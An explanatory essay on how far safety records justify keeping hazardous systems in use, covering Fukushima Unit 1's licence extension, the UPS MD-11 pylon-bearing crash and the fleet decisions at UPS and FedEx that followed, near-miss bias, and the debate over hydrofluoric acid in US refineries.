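Unit 1, the oldest reactor at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, began commercial operation on 26 March 1971. On 7 February 2011, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry gave permission for it to run beyond its fortieth anniversary, according to the newsletter of CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. *Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 got 10 year license extension*, by the American campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports that the extension was for ten years and that the reactor had a technical review and some modifications in 2010, citing the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The earthquake and tsunami struck on 11 March, 32 days after the ministry gave permission, and Unit 1 melted down.

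Forty years without an accident at one reactor were never strong evidence of safety, because they only support an upper bound of about 7% a year on the chance of an accident. Those years also included few tests of the hazard that eventually caused one. A sea wall is tested when a large wave arrives, which may not happen in forty years of operation. For a hazard like this, an operator needs to count the occasions on which the danger was present.

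The ministry considered more than the clean record. In a similar case the year before, the operator of the Mihama 1 reactor submitted an assessment of ageing and a long-term maintenance plan, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactor cleared for extended operation*. If the review of Unit 1 had the same scope, it mainly examined whether the equipment was wearing out. Checking for wear was sensible, but the tsunami also led to meltdowns at Units 2 and 3, which were younger.

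An accident soon after a decision does not prove that the decision was unreasonable, since unlikely events happen. CNIC notes that Fukushima's Unit 1 was the third Japanese reactor to receive permission to run past 40 years, after Tsuruga 1 and Mihama 1. Neither of the other two has had a comparable accident, so people who cite only Fukushima are also being selective.

### When a safe record is good evidence

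A long safe record is still excellent evidence against failures that would have happened often. If the company's controller caused a small leak once every five years at a typical plant, we would expect about 40 leaks in 200 plant-years, so a clean record practically rules out that rate. Zhao and colleagues found that a record can also show that a system meets a modest safety target, even when failures are rare. For farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 miles takes fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles if the assessor starts with strong evidence that the design is safe.

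Some systems can also build up experience much faster in testing than in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes one decision a month could be tested to the aircraft standard in 16 days, while one that makes ten decisions a second would need 1.1 million years. They warn that each test of a slow system usually takes longer than that, and that someone has to check every answer. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but say the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the checking can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what an assessor can show depends on the system.

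Engineers can gain even more by testing the parts of a system separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system for driving in traffic jams. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar misses once and the radar misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the car will miss about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

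The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 happens in conditions that blind all three sensors. The car's failure probability would then be about ten times higher, yet there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to backup software in 1993. In the experiments they cite, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them. Werling and colleagues describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis.

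A safe record is also better for limiting the expected loss than for proving that a failure probability is very low. Suppose the company's engineers can defend 90% confidence that the controller has no fault that could cause a catastrophe, but can say nothing about the other 10%. Before the plants had run, there could have been a 10% chance that the controller was almost certain to fail in its first year, for an expected loss of up to $300 million a plant. After 200 clean plant-years, such a controller is no longer plausible. The expected loss is now highest if the remaining 10% represents a failure probability of about 1 in 200 a year, and even then it is at most about $590,000 per plant per year.

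That is well below the $1.5 million a year that replacement costs, so the record and the design evidence together justify keeping the controller, although neither would be enough alone. The conclusion holds as long as the engineers can defend at least 77% confidence that there is no such fault, the plant-years were independent, and conditions stay the same. For a learned controller, the engineers would probably have to base that confidence on the interlocks around it, which are simple enough to check.

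## Why did one airline retire the MD-11 and another keep it?

The three-engined MD-11 entered service in 1990. Passenger airlines gave it up years ago, but UPS, FedEx and a smaller carrier, Western Global, still had MD-11 freighters in 2025. On 4 November that year, UPS Flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Hawaii when its left engine broke away, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died of injuries 51 days later.

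### How the engine came off

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found a broken bearing from the back of the pylon. According to the NTSB's January 2026 *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the pylon ends in two fittings, each with a thick metal eye called a lug. The lugs hold a single spherical bearing, a ball inside a ring called a race, which connects the pylon to a bracket on the wing.

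Fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time a part takes a load, had started around the whole edge of a groove in the race's inner surface. They had spread through about 75% of the broken surface before the remaining metal gave way and the race split in two. In its report on a public hearing in May 2026, the aviation news site AVweb described an NTSB animation that shows the lugs then cracking and breaking, which released the pylon.

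Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it merged with the original manufacturer in 1997, already knew that these races could split. In February 2011, it sent operators a service letter about four failures on three aircraft, all of which had started at the groove. Boeing said it had reviewed the problem and concluded that it did not endanger flight. It recommended a bearing without the groove whenever an old one needed replacing, but operators could still fit a new bearing of the old design, with the same flaw.

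The NTSB later found nine operator reports covering ten broken, displaced bearing races. Boeing had put only two of the reports through its formal safety review and judged both harmless. After the crash, inspectors found displaced races on three more UPS MD-11s and on one DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor. UPS inspected 26 aircraft, according to Z93 Country (2026), a local radio station. Including the one that crashed, at least 4 of UPS's 27 MD-11s had a broken bearing, so the flaw was fairly common in its fleet.

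Ten broken races without a lost engine do not show that a broken race is safe. If each broken race had a 1-in-4 chance of causing the aircraft to lose an engine, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing ten harmless cases in a row. In 2011, Boeing had only four cases, and four harmless cases would have been about as likely even if half of all broken races led to the loss of an engine. Inspections also cut these cases short, because a broken race could do no more damage to the lugs once mechanics had found and replaced it. Boeing's conclusion therefore depended on its engineering analysis.

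### How the part's classification limited inspection

Aircraft engineers classify structural parts by what would happen if they failed. A former Boeing safety engineer, writing for AVweb after the hearing, describes two main classes: principal structural elements, whose failure through fatigue could destroy the aircraft, and secondary structural items, whose failure could not. Principal elements need stricter fatigue analysis, and mechanics usually inspect them more often.

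The MD-11's pylon lugs and their bearing were in the secondary class. In 2015, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to extend the inspection interval for the engine mounts from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. By then, operators had reported at least five bearing failures at between 6,058 and 13,650 flights, well before the original interval would have ended. At the hearing, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

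The longer interval, 29,260 flights, meant almost no inspection. The aircraft that crashed was 34 years old and had roughly 7,000 flights to go before its next detailed inspection, according to NewsChannel 5's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026). That implies it had made about 22,000 flights, or 650 a year. At that rate, an aircraft takes about 45 years to reach 29,260 flights.

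UPS also had mechanics look over the pylon every 72 months, most recently in 2021, without removing it from the wing. But the bearing sits deep inside the mount, where damage is hard to see unless someone takes the engine off. Engineers had decided that broken bearings did not matter much, so mechanics had few chances to find the breaks that might have corrected that classification.

### Who was responsible?

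UPS never required the closer inspection Boeing had developed for the bearing. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), UPS explained that Boeing had said the failures did not threaten flight safety and that existing inspections were sufficient. UPS also said that Boeing put the new procedure in the maintenance manual but not in the federally approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory.

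In Boeing's favour, it had warned operators, offered a better bearing and told mechanics what to look for. But its letter said that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient and also that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted. UPS and its maintenance contractor, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, both point to this contradiction. The contractor also says that UPS asked its mechanics to check for corrosion, not for signs of bearing failure.

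Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had not realised a failed bearing could lead to broken lugs. FAA witnesses said that sparse reports and inconsistent part names made it hard to find trends in their defect data.

UPS went further and claimed that it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure. Homendy stopped that discussion as speculative. The claim may be true of a cracked race that is still in place, but it is harder to believe of a displaced race, because inspectors found three displaced races on UPS aircraft after the crash.

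UPS had some reason to trust Boeing, which knew far more about the loads on the mount. But UPS had also learned from the letter that a part holding its engines on had broken four times, and it could easily have asked Boeing why that was harmless.

### Why near misses look like proof of safety

A mechanic who finds a broken bearing race, replaces it and returns the aircraft to service has learned that races break, but will find it much easier to remember the good news that this one broke without causing a crash.

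Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this reaction in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a spacecraft project manager who made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story. The mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

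In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe dust storm was likely. They knew such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who were told nothing about earlier storms. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to how dangerous the drive felt, not to a new calculation of the odds.

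Some change of mind would have been reasonable. If the chance of damage were 40%, a rover would cross three storms undamaged only 22% of the time, so a few safe crossings are a reason to suspect that the true figure is lower. People may also take more risks with an imaginary rover than with a real aircraft.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern among professionals. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is her account of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first seen heat damage to the rubber seals in these joints in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but after analysing it they concluded that the seals had enough margin and accepted the damage as a known risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they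 had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which by themselves showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at flights with undamaged seals. It found damage on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

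Vaughan's explanation only partly fits the MD-11. Boeing examined some broken bearings, accepted them as harmless, and kept that view after several more failures. But NASA's engineers reviewed the seal damage flight after flight, whereas most of the bearing reports never reached Boeing's formal safety review. People can't get used to a pattern they haven't seen, so poor record-keeping was also part of the cause.

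A more useful question about a near miss is what prevented the catastrophe. If an interlock shut down a plant as designed, the event is some evidence that the interlock works. In the bearing failures, the lugs had held, but nobody seems to have known how long they would keep holding with a broken bearing race inside them.

### Two decisions about the same aircraft

The FAA grounded the MD-11 within days of the crash. UPS had retired all its MD-11s by the end of December. In its results for that quarter, UPS (2026) said that it had accelerated its fleet modernisation plans and recorded an after-tax charge of $137 million to write off the aircraft.

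That non-cash charge was for the value the MD-11s still had in UPS's accounts, which is a sunk cost. The cost of replacing them was separate, and came from buying or hiring other aircraft, or carrying less freight.

FedEx chose to wait for a repair. It owned 34 MD-11s, 25 of which were flying before the grounding, according to Supply Chain Dive (2026). Lost revenue and payments to other carriers to move some of its freight cost the company $120 million in the first full quarter. It expected to lose up to $55 million more in the next.

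FedEx does not seem to have depended on the MD-11 much more than UPS did. The aircraft made up about 9% of UPS's fleet, according to PortCalls' *UPS posts $24.5B revenue, $2.6B operating profit in Q4 2025*. FedEx's *Annual Report 2026* lists 29 MD-11s among 700 aircraft in May 2026, after the company had retired five. Nearly half of the 700 are small propeller aircraft, so the MD-11s were 4% of the fleet but about 8% of the jets. They provided about 11% of the fleet's total payload capacity.

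The companies differed more in how easily they could do without the MD-11. UPS expected 18 new Boeing 767s over the following 15 months, according to CAPA's *UPS retires MD-11F fleet in 4Q2025*. Based on the payloads in FedEx's report, 18 of these smaller jets can carry about as much as 12 MD-11s, so they would replace less than half of the lost capacity. But UPS's domestic revenue fell throughout 2025, and Air Cargo News reports that MD-11s flew largely on domestic routes. FedEx's domestic package volumes were rising, and in May 2026 it had only ten large Boeing freighters on order, to be delivered over two years.

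Doing without the MD-11s would cost FedEx $55 million a quarter, or $220 million a year. If we assume a crash costs a round $1 billion, the break-even rule implies that immediate retirement would have paid only if it prevented more than roughly one crash every four and a half years. The yearly cost would probably have fallen as FedEx found other aircraft, which would strengthen the case for retirement, as would a higher crash cost. Even so, FedEx had a good reason to prefer a repair if it worked, and UPS could reasonably retire the same aircraft because doing so cost it less.

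The two airlines also differ partly in when they retire the MD-11, since FedEx already planned to retire its own by 2032. BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that FedEx announced an order for 16 Boeing freighters in December 2026. Eight will arrive by 2029. The other eight are a model that regulators have yet to certify and will arrive between 2032 and 2034.

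### How good is the repair?

Boeing designed, tested and produced a new bearing for the mount by spring 2026. FreightWaves' *FedEx prepares to reactivate grounded MD-11 fleet in May* quotes an internal bulletin in which FedEx said its own engineers and inspectors had validated Boeing's maintenance procedure. The FAA approved the procedure and required airlines to replace the part before flying. FedEx planned a three-day refresher course for pilots who had not flown the aircraft for months. It resumed flights in May and had most of the fleet back in service by 30 September.

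McGarvey (2026), a Democratic congressman from Kentucky, had asked the FAA in April to ground the MD-11 permanently. His letter says accidents have destroyed at least ten MD-11s since 1990, and no other wide-body jet still flying in the United States has a higher rate of such losses. It also says UPS retired its MD-11s over safety concerns, but the earnings release the letter cites gives fleet modernisation as the reason.

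McGarvey's best argument is that the MD-11 has other problems. He cites its instability on landing, which a new bearing in the engine mount does not correct. If many of the MD-11's accidents happened on landing, the repair removes only part of the risk that retirement would.

On 25 November 2026, a FedEx MD-11 ran off the end of a runway at Miami in the rain, without injuring its crew. IBTimes UK's *FedEx Cargo Jet Overruns Miami Airport Runway, Disrupting Thanksgiving Travel* reports that FedEx's statement named no technical fault. In September, a Boeing 767, the type that UPS is buying, had overrun another runway at the same airport and killed five people, as AVweb's *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami* notes. Neither accident is much evidence of which type is safer, so the MD-11 overrun doesn't prove that McGarvey was right.

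The investigation of the Louisville crash is also unfinished. The NTSB's case page, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), lists a preliminary report and the January update but no final report. In July 2026, ABC News reported that the final report might not appear until late that year or early 2027. FedEx and the FAA therefore relied on Boeing's engineering analysis before the investigators had reached a conclusion, and Boeing's earlier analysis had found the broken bearings harmless. But they had better evidence this time, including the broken bearing and inspections of other aircraft.

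In 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine during take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Regulators grounded the DC-10, then let it fly again because the NTSB found that maintenance workers had damaged the aircraft while using a forklift to reattach the engine. That finding correctly explained the Chicago crash, but it was too narrow to rule out other ways an engine could come off.

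FedEx's uneventful flights since May do not show whether the repair works, because fatigue takes years to develop. If its aircraft fly about 650 times a year, as the one at Louisville did, a new bearing will take more than nine years to reach 6,058 flights, the lowest count at which the old design is known to have failed. By FedEx's planned retirement date in 2032, it would have made only about 4,000. That supports FedEx's plan, since replacing a part helps when its failure rate rises with age. But the argument holds only if the new bearing lasts at least as long as the old one did and FedEx retires the aircraft on schedule.

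## Why do refineries keep using hydrofluoric acid?

About 40 American refineries use hydrofluoric acid and have no date for stopping, whereas FedEx expects to stop flying the MD-11 by 2032. Unlike the invented company with its 20 controllers, the refineries have a replacement that engineers have understood for decades, an acid that barely evaporates and that their competitors use to make the same product. The refiners argue that converting would cost too much, that drivers need the gasoline and that the industry already manages hydrofluoric acid safely.

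### What the acid does

Refineries make much of their gasoline by breaking heavy oil into smaller molecules in a unit called a fluid catalytic cracker. Some of the resulting molecules are too small for liquid fuel. An alkylation unit joins these light gases, using a strong acid as a catalyst. The product, alkylate, is valuable for blending because it has a high octane rating, evaporates slowly and contains almost no sulfur.

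The acid can be hydrofluoric acid (HF) or sulfuric acid. Becht's *Critical Considerations and Factors for US Refiners to Address* (2022) puts American capacity in 2021 at about 500,000 barrels a day with HF and 550,000 with sulfuric acid. Refiners chose between them according to location, available land and the gases they had to process. A sulfuric acid unit uses about 200 times as much acid as an HF unit, so the refinery has to regenerate the spent acid or send it away. Becht counted 41 refineries with HF units. The US Environmental Protection Agency's proposal *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 43 for 2023.

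HF boils at about 20°C, so acid that escapes from a warm, pressurised unit can form a cloud that drifts beyond the refinery fence. The acid burns the lungs and can disturb the heart by binding calcium in the blood. The EPA calls it lethal at 30 parts per million, the level that American workplace-safety officials class as immediately dangerous to life or health. Sulfuric acid also causes severe burns, but it boils at over 300°C and mostly stays on the ground when it spills.

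### What would conversion cost?

Becht is an engineering consultancy. Its paper lists two staff members of AFPM, the refiners' trade association, as contacts, and an appendix refers to a project proposal with AFPM in its file name. AFPM therefore probably commissioned the paper, although Becht never says so outright. It gives these costs for one refinery:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
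| Assessment of safer alternatives | $1 million | $2 million |
| New sulfuric acid alkylation unit | $200 million | $850 million |
| Clean-up and demolition of the HF unit | $30 million | $30 million |
| Plant to regenerate spent acid | $131 million | $131 million |
| Total | $362 million | $1,013 million |

The figure for the new unit is in 2021 dollars and leaves out later inflation and work outside the unit's boundary. The table also omits lost production. If a refinery has room for a new unit only where the old one stands, Becht expects a gap of about three years between closing the old unit and starting the new one. The replacement cost for such a refinery could be well above the total shown.

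Other parts of the estimate look too high. Becht says that new sulfuric acid units at all 41 refineries would cost $15 billion to $41 billion, before assessment, demolition and acid handling. But at $200 million to $850 million each, 41 units would cost $8 billion to $35 billion. The higher range matches 41 times the totals in the table, so it seems to include those extras already. Its upper end also assumes that every refinery needs the most expensive unit. Becht's capacity figures imply that the average HF unit produces about 12,000 barrels a day, but its demolition and regeneration estimates are for a unit producing 20,000. Every refinery must eventually demolish its HF unit anyway, so conversion only brings that cost forward.

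One sentence in the paper also misstates the cost of assessing safer alternatives as $360 million to $1 billion, which is the cost of the whole conversion. The table gives the cost of an assessment as $1 million to $2 million.

The EPA found estimates ranging from $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing an HF unit. The actual cost of a completed conversion would be better evidence than these estimates. Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery replaced HF with an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at around room temperature, and announced the start-up in April 2021. A refinery can therefore change its catalyst and stay open. However, the unit makes only about 5,000 barrels a day and uses a different process, so its cost would be a poor guide to the cost of a large sulfuric acid unit.

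Engineers also disagree about whether the newer processes are ready. In October 2022, Becht described the ionic liquid as undergoing commercial testing at one American refinery, and concluded that only sulfuric acid had enough operating history to recommend. It counted fewer than ten ionic liquid units worldwide and two that used a solid catalyst, both in China. In the same month, the CSB, a federal board that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, described Chevron's unit as operating at commercial scale in *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022). Both descriptions can be accurate, since one working unit shows that a process works but not that it will run reliably for 30 years. The refiners' caution about new catalysts doesn't apply to sulfuric acid, which has been in use for more than 75 years.

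Becht calculates that a new sulfuric acid unit would cost between 30% and 110% of the value of the refinery it served. PBF Energy bought the refinery at Torrance, California, for $538 million in 2016, and a 2022 sale valued one in Toledo, Ohio, at $600 million. An owner facing a cost near 110% might well close the refinery instead of converting it. A low sale price shows that the owner would struggle to pay for conversion, but it doesn't reduce the danger to people living nearby. The Torrance price may also have been unusually low, because the refinery had suffered a major explosion the year before.

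Switching to sulfuric acid costs a refinery much less if it needs a new alkylation unit anyway. Becht estimates that a sulfuric acid unit costs only 5% to 10% more to build than an HF unit, or roughly $10 million to $77 million by its own figures, plus the cost of handling the acid. Most of the expense of conversion comes from scrapping a unit that still works. A refiner could avoid much of that expense by waiting to convert until the old unit wears out, but the hazard would remain until then.

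### How much gasoline is at stake?

An alkylation unit is hard to remove by itself. The cracker produces light gases continuously, and Becht says that refineries have no other economic use for isobutane, one of the main ingredients in alkylation. Shutting down the alkylation unit would probably mean shutting down the cracker too. In refineries that have both, they supply about 60% of the gasoline.

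Refineries with HF units can process 6.5 to 7 million barrels of crude oil a day, about half of which becomes gasoline. Becht expects that a ban would close four to nine of them, with a combined capacity of about 700,000 barrels a day, and reduce the American gasoline supply by 4.4% to 4.8%. That estimate treats about 60% of the crude as becoming gasoline, although the text gives the share as 50%, which would make the loss about 4%. If all the refineries with HF units closed at once, the United States would lose more than a third of its gasoline supply.

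A loss of 4% could still raise prices sharply for a while, since most people cannot quickly drive less. Becht says lost alkylate would be hardest to replace on the East and West Coasts, but they have only 12% of the country's HF capacity. Most of the rest is in the Midwest and on the Gulf Coast. Becht thinks Midwestern refiners are more likely to convert than close, because Chicago and Milwaukee need the cleaner gasoline that alkylate helps to make. Its forecast of closures depends on predicting what refiners would choose to do, and it appears in a paper for refiners, who have reason to make a ban look costly.

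The timing of conversions could matter as much as their price. Suppose no refinery had room for a second unit and the industry spread 41 conversions evenly over 15 years. If each site went three years without alkylation, about eight refineries, a fifth of the total, would be without it at any time. That would be a serious loss of supply even with careful scheduling. But a refinery with spare land could build the new unit while the old one kept running, and supply would hardly fall. The number of refineries with enough land is therefore one of the most useful facts a regulator could collect.

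### What happened in three accidents?

In February 2015, an explosion at the Torrance refinery, then owned by ExxonMobil, threw a piece of debris weighing about 40 tons to within a few feet of a vessel containing HF. In April 2018, an explosion at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, threw debris that punctured an asphalt tank, and the leaking asphalt caught fire. The refinery's HF tank stood closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank did, but the debris missed it. Officials evacuated much of the city. The CSB investigated both accidents and found that neither the Torrance vessel nor the Superior tank released HF.

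Both explosions began in the catalytic cracker. Nearby equipment can endanger even a perfectly maintained alkylation unit, so a refinery's record of preventing acid leaks covers only part of the hazard.

The accident in Philadelphia on 21 June 2019 began in the alkylation unit. According to the CSB, HF had corroded a steel pipe elbow until it burst, releasing a cloud that was about 95% propane and 2.5% HF. The cloud caught fire two minutes later. The control room operator then started a system that drained about 339,000 pounds of HF into a separate drum.

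The operator also tried to turn on water cannons that wash HF out of the air, but the fire had cut the control link to their pumps and the backup power had failed. About 40 minutes into the release, a worker started a pump by hand. By then, there had been three explosions in the unit, and the largest had thrown a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River.

The refinery's owner estimated that 5,239 pounds of HF escaped from the equipment. The water caught 1,968 pounds, and the other 3,271, about 1% of the acid in the unit, reached the atmosphere. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries, and the CSB knew of no harm outside the refinery. The accident caused an estimated $750 million of property damage, close to the price of a large new alkylation unit. Five days later, the owner announced that it would close the refinery, so the region lost the supply anyway.

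Refiners can fairly say that the most important safeguard worked, since the drain saved almost 99% of the acid. But the water cannons failed in the kind of fire the refinery needed them for. Both safeguards had to be activated during the emergency, and the fire could have disabled the drain's controls too. The CSB concluded that such safeguards can fail in major fires and explosions.

### Does the industry standard make HF safe enough?

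The refiners' main response to such accidents is Recommended Practice 751, a standard for HF units from the American Petroleum Institute (API), another industry group. Becht calls it the most rigorous document on the subject and says that releases have typically fallen after each new edition. The standard may well have caused these declines, but if API tends to revise it after an unusually bad period, releases would often fall afterwards even if the revision had no effect, because such periods are usually followed by more typical ones.

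The Philadelphia elbow contained a lot of nickel and copper, which make steel corrode faster in HF. In 2003, researchers had published work on safe levels of these metals, and API changed its guidance for new steel. But the CSB found that neither API nor the refinery's owners had required inspectors to check every existing pipe component. Neighbouring pieces of pipe had less nickel and copper and were still thick, so measuring them did not reveal the elbow's thinning. API added the inspection requirement after the accident.

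That change should prevent similar failures, but it came about 18 years after the research, too late to help one refinery. The CSB has since asked API to require two more safeguards: fire protection for the wiring of critical safety systems, and valves that operators can close remotely to isolate large vessels.

Inherently safer design reduces the hazard itself instead of adding protection around it. A refinery can store less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions or simplify the process. The next best choice is usually a passive safeguard such as a blast wall, which works without anyone switching it on. Active safeguards, such as alarms and water cannons, come next, and procedures that staff have to follow come last. Replacing hydrofluoric acid with sulfuric acid reduces the hazard of a toxic cloud, but the refinery would still have the same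 flammable gases. The Philadelphia refinery fire burned mostly propane and other hydrocarbons, and a similar fire could happen at a sulfuric acid unit.

### Is sulfuric acid safer overall?

Becht argues that converting to sulfuric acid would add new risks without improving public safety. Its best evidence is that a sulfuric acid unit of 20,000 barrels a day would need about 500 truck trips a month to bring in fresh acid and take away spent acid, which contains toxic sulfur dioxide. Some of those trucks would crash, and although HF also travels by road, the amounts are far smaller.

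A refinery can avoid most of these journeys by regenerating the acid on site, and the $131 million in Becht's table is for the plant to do this. Becht includes that plant in its cost estimate but assumes in its safety argument that refineries don't build it. A refinery would face either the full cost of the plant or the full risk of the journeys, though without the plant it would also have to pay an outside company to regenerate the acid.

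Even with the trucks, the two hazards differ in scale. A crash can injure or kill people near the road, and a leaking tanker of spent acid may force an evacuation, but a truck holds far less acid than the 339,000 pounds of HF in the Philadelphia unit, and most of what spills stays on the ground. Conversion would replace a small chance of a disaster affecting a town with more local accidents. Becht's claim that this "does not change the risk profile" is hard to defend. A more reasonable argument would be that the extra road accidents might kill as many people on average, and a refinery would need to study its own routes and the people living along them to settle that question.

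The United Steelworkers, a union that represents refinery workers, argued against the acid in *A Risk Too Great* (2013), which the EPA cites when it acknowledges that refineries have successfully used safer alternatives. Some refiners have instead added a chemical to their HF so that less of it evaporates. The Torrance Refinery Action Alliance, a residents' group whose papers Becht cites, argued that units using this modified HF are as dangerous as ordinary ones. The group also objected that the only large-scale tests had left out modified HF heated above its boiling point, when escaping acid vaporises most readily. That is a strong objection if the acid in refineries is that hot, because testing at lower temperatures would make the additive look more effective than it is.

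### What have regulators required?

The residents came closest to a ban in southern California, where two refineries, at Torrance and Wilmington, used modified HF. In 2017, the regional air regulator began work on a rule that could have forced the refineries to phase it out. In 2019, the regulator dropped that plan and accepted their voluntary commitments to add safeguards. The agreement brought some protection sooner than a new unit could have, but the refineries kept using the acid.

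Federal rules have changed direction several times, which makes them a poor basis for investing in a unit that will last for decades. In 2017, the EPA required refineries and some other plants to study safer alternatives and whether they were practicable. It withdrew the requirement in 2019 and brought it back in a stronger form in 2024. According to Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026), every administration since Obama's has amended the EPA programme that sets these rules.

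The 2024 rule gave every refinery with an HF unit until 10 May 2027 to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable. Each refinery also had to adopt at least one practicable passive safeguard, or a combination of other measures that gave similar protection, but none had to replace the acid. The EPA expected the measures to cost 662 refineries and chemical plants about $169 million a year, or roughly $255,000 each. By comparison, the conversion total in Becht's table is equivalent to $18 million to $51 million a year for a single refinery at a 5% discount rate. The high price of conversion is therefore a weak argument against the rule.

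In February 2026, the EPA proposed to drop all these duties for existing plants and to require an initial assessment only for new processes. It argues that owners know their plants best, and that replacing one chemical can introduce unrecognised hazards. It would rather inspect plants that have had accidents and order improvements where necessary. This has some merit, because a past accident is one of the best predictors of another. But a refinery's first serious accident could be catastrophic, so a regulator that waits for accidents may act too late.

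The EPA also compares costs with past damage. Accidents at the 662 plants cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The safety measures would have to prevent at least 60% of that to pay for themselves, or 75% with the cost of the assessments included, and the EPA knows of no evidence that they would prevent that much. This test is sensible for ordinary accidents, but it gives no weight to a large release of HF over a town, because none happened in those ten years.

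Past accidents alone would not justify conversion either. They cost HF refineries about $3 million a year each, even including accidents in other units, far less than the $18 million to $51 million a year that conversion would cost. The case for replacing the acid depends on the risk of a large release, which has not happened. If such a release would cost $30 billion, then by the break-even rule conversion pays if it prevents more than one every 600 to 1,700 years at each refinery. Ten years without a large release at 43 refineries do not rule out a rate as high as one every 140 years at each refinery.

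Six of the 43 refineries accounted for 89% of the accident costs, and the EPA infers that most of the others are managing their risks well. That may be true, but when a few large accidents cause most of the damage, most refineries will have a good record in any ten-year period, including some that have just been lucky.

The EPA's evidence about the rules themselves has the same weakness. New Jersey already requires plants to review safer technology, and in 2019 the EPA concluded from accident rates there and elsewhere that such rules did not help. In 2022, it decided that New Jersey's refineries and chemical plants had too few accidents, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion. The later judgement was right, and it means that the accident rates can't show that New Jersey's rules have worked either.

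National accident counts do not settle the matter. The EPA reports that accidents at plants in its programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* reports that accidents rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, based on reports to the CSB. The two counts cover different accidents and years, and neither is specific to HF.

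The EPA (2026) extended the comment deadline for its proposal to 11 May. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). On 24 September, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*). Unless the EPA finalizes the proposal in time, refineries will have to meet the 2024 requirements next May.

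### Which disagreements could facts settle?

Refiners and their critics disagree about several things that engineers could check, such as which refineries have room for a second unit, what a completed conversion cost, how hot the modified acid is, and which roads the sulfuric acid would use. Much of this varies from site to site, so the assessments the EPA required in 2024 would be a good way to collect the information. The EPA justifies withdrawing them partly by citing a lack of data showing that they reduce accidents, but without them it would learn less about existing refineries, where nearly all the HF is. Even good assessments will leave the chance of a large release uncertain, though they could narrow the range.

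Better facts would not settle who should pay for conversion. At 5% a year, Becht's $15 billion to $41 billion comes to about half a cent to one and a half cents per gallon of gasoline sold in the United States, before any change in running costs. Many drivers would never notice that increase, but a refiner that converts alone cannot easily raise its prices, because it competes with refineries that already use sulfuric acid or have kept HF. Becht complains that a ban would penalise only the companies with HF units. People living near those units could reply that they already bear a risk for gasoline that other people buy.

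## Is it better to wait and learn more?

A refinery that converts from hydrofluoric acid today can't get its money back if engineers later find that a large release was almost impossible. If it waits and a release happens, it can't undo the release either. An operator deciding whether to convert now or study the question for another year has to weigh the first fact, which favors waiting, against the second, which favors converting now.

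### Irreversible spending

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but if the government waits, it can still build the canal later. McDonald and Siegel conclude that it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. The same applies to a company buying equipment it cannot resell. By waiting, the company can invest if prospects improve and walk away if they worsen. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". A company that could always recover its full outlay would have no reason to wait.

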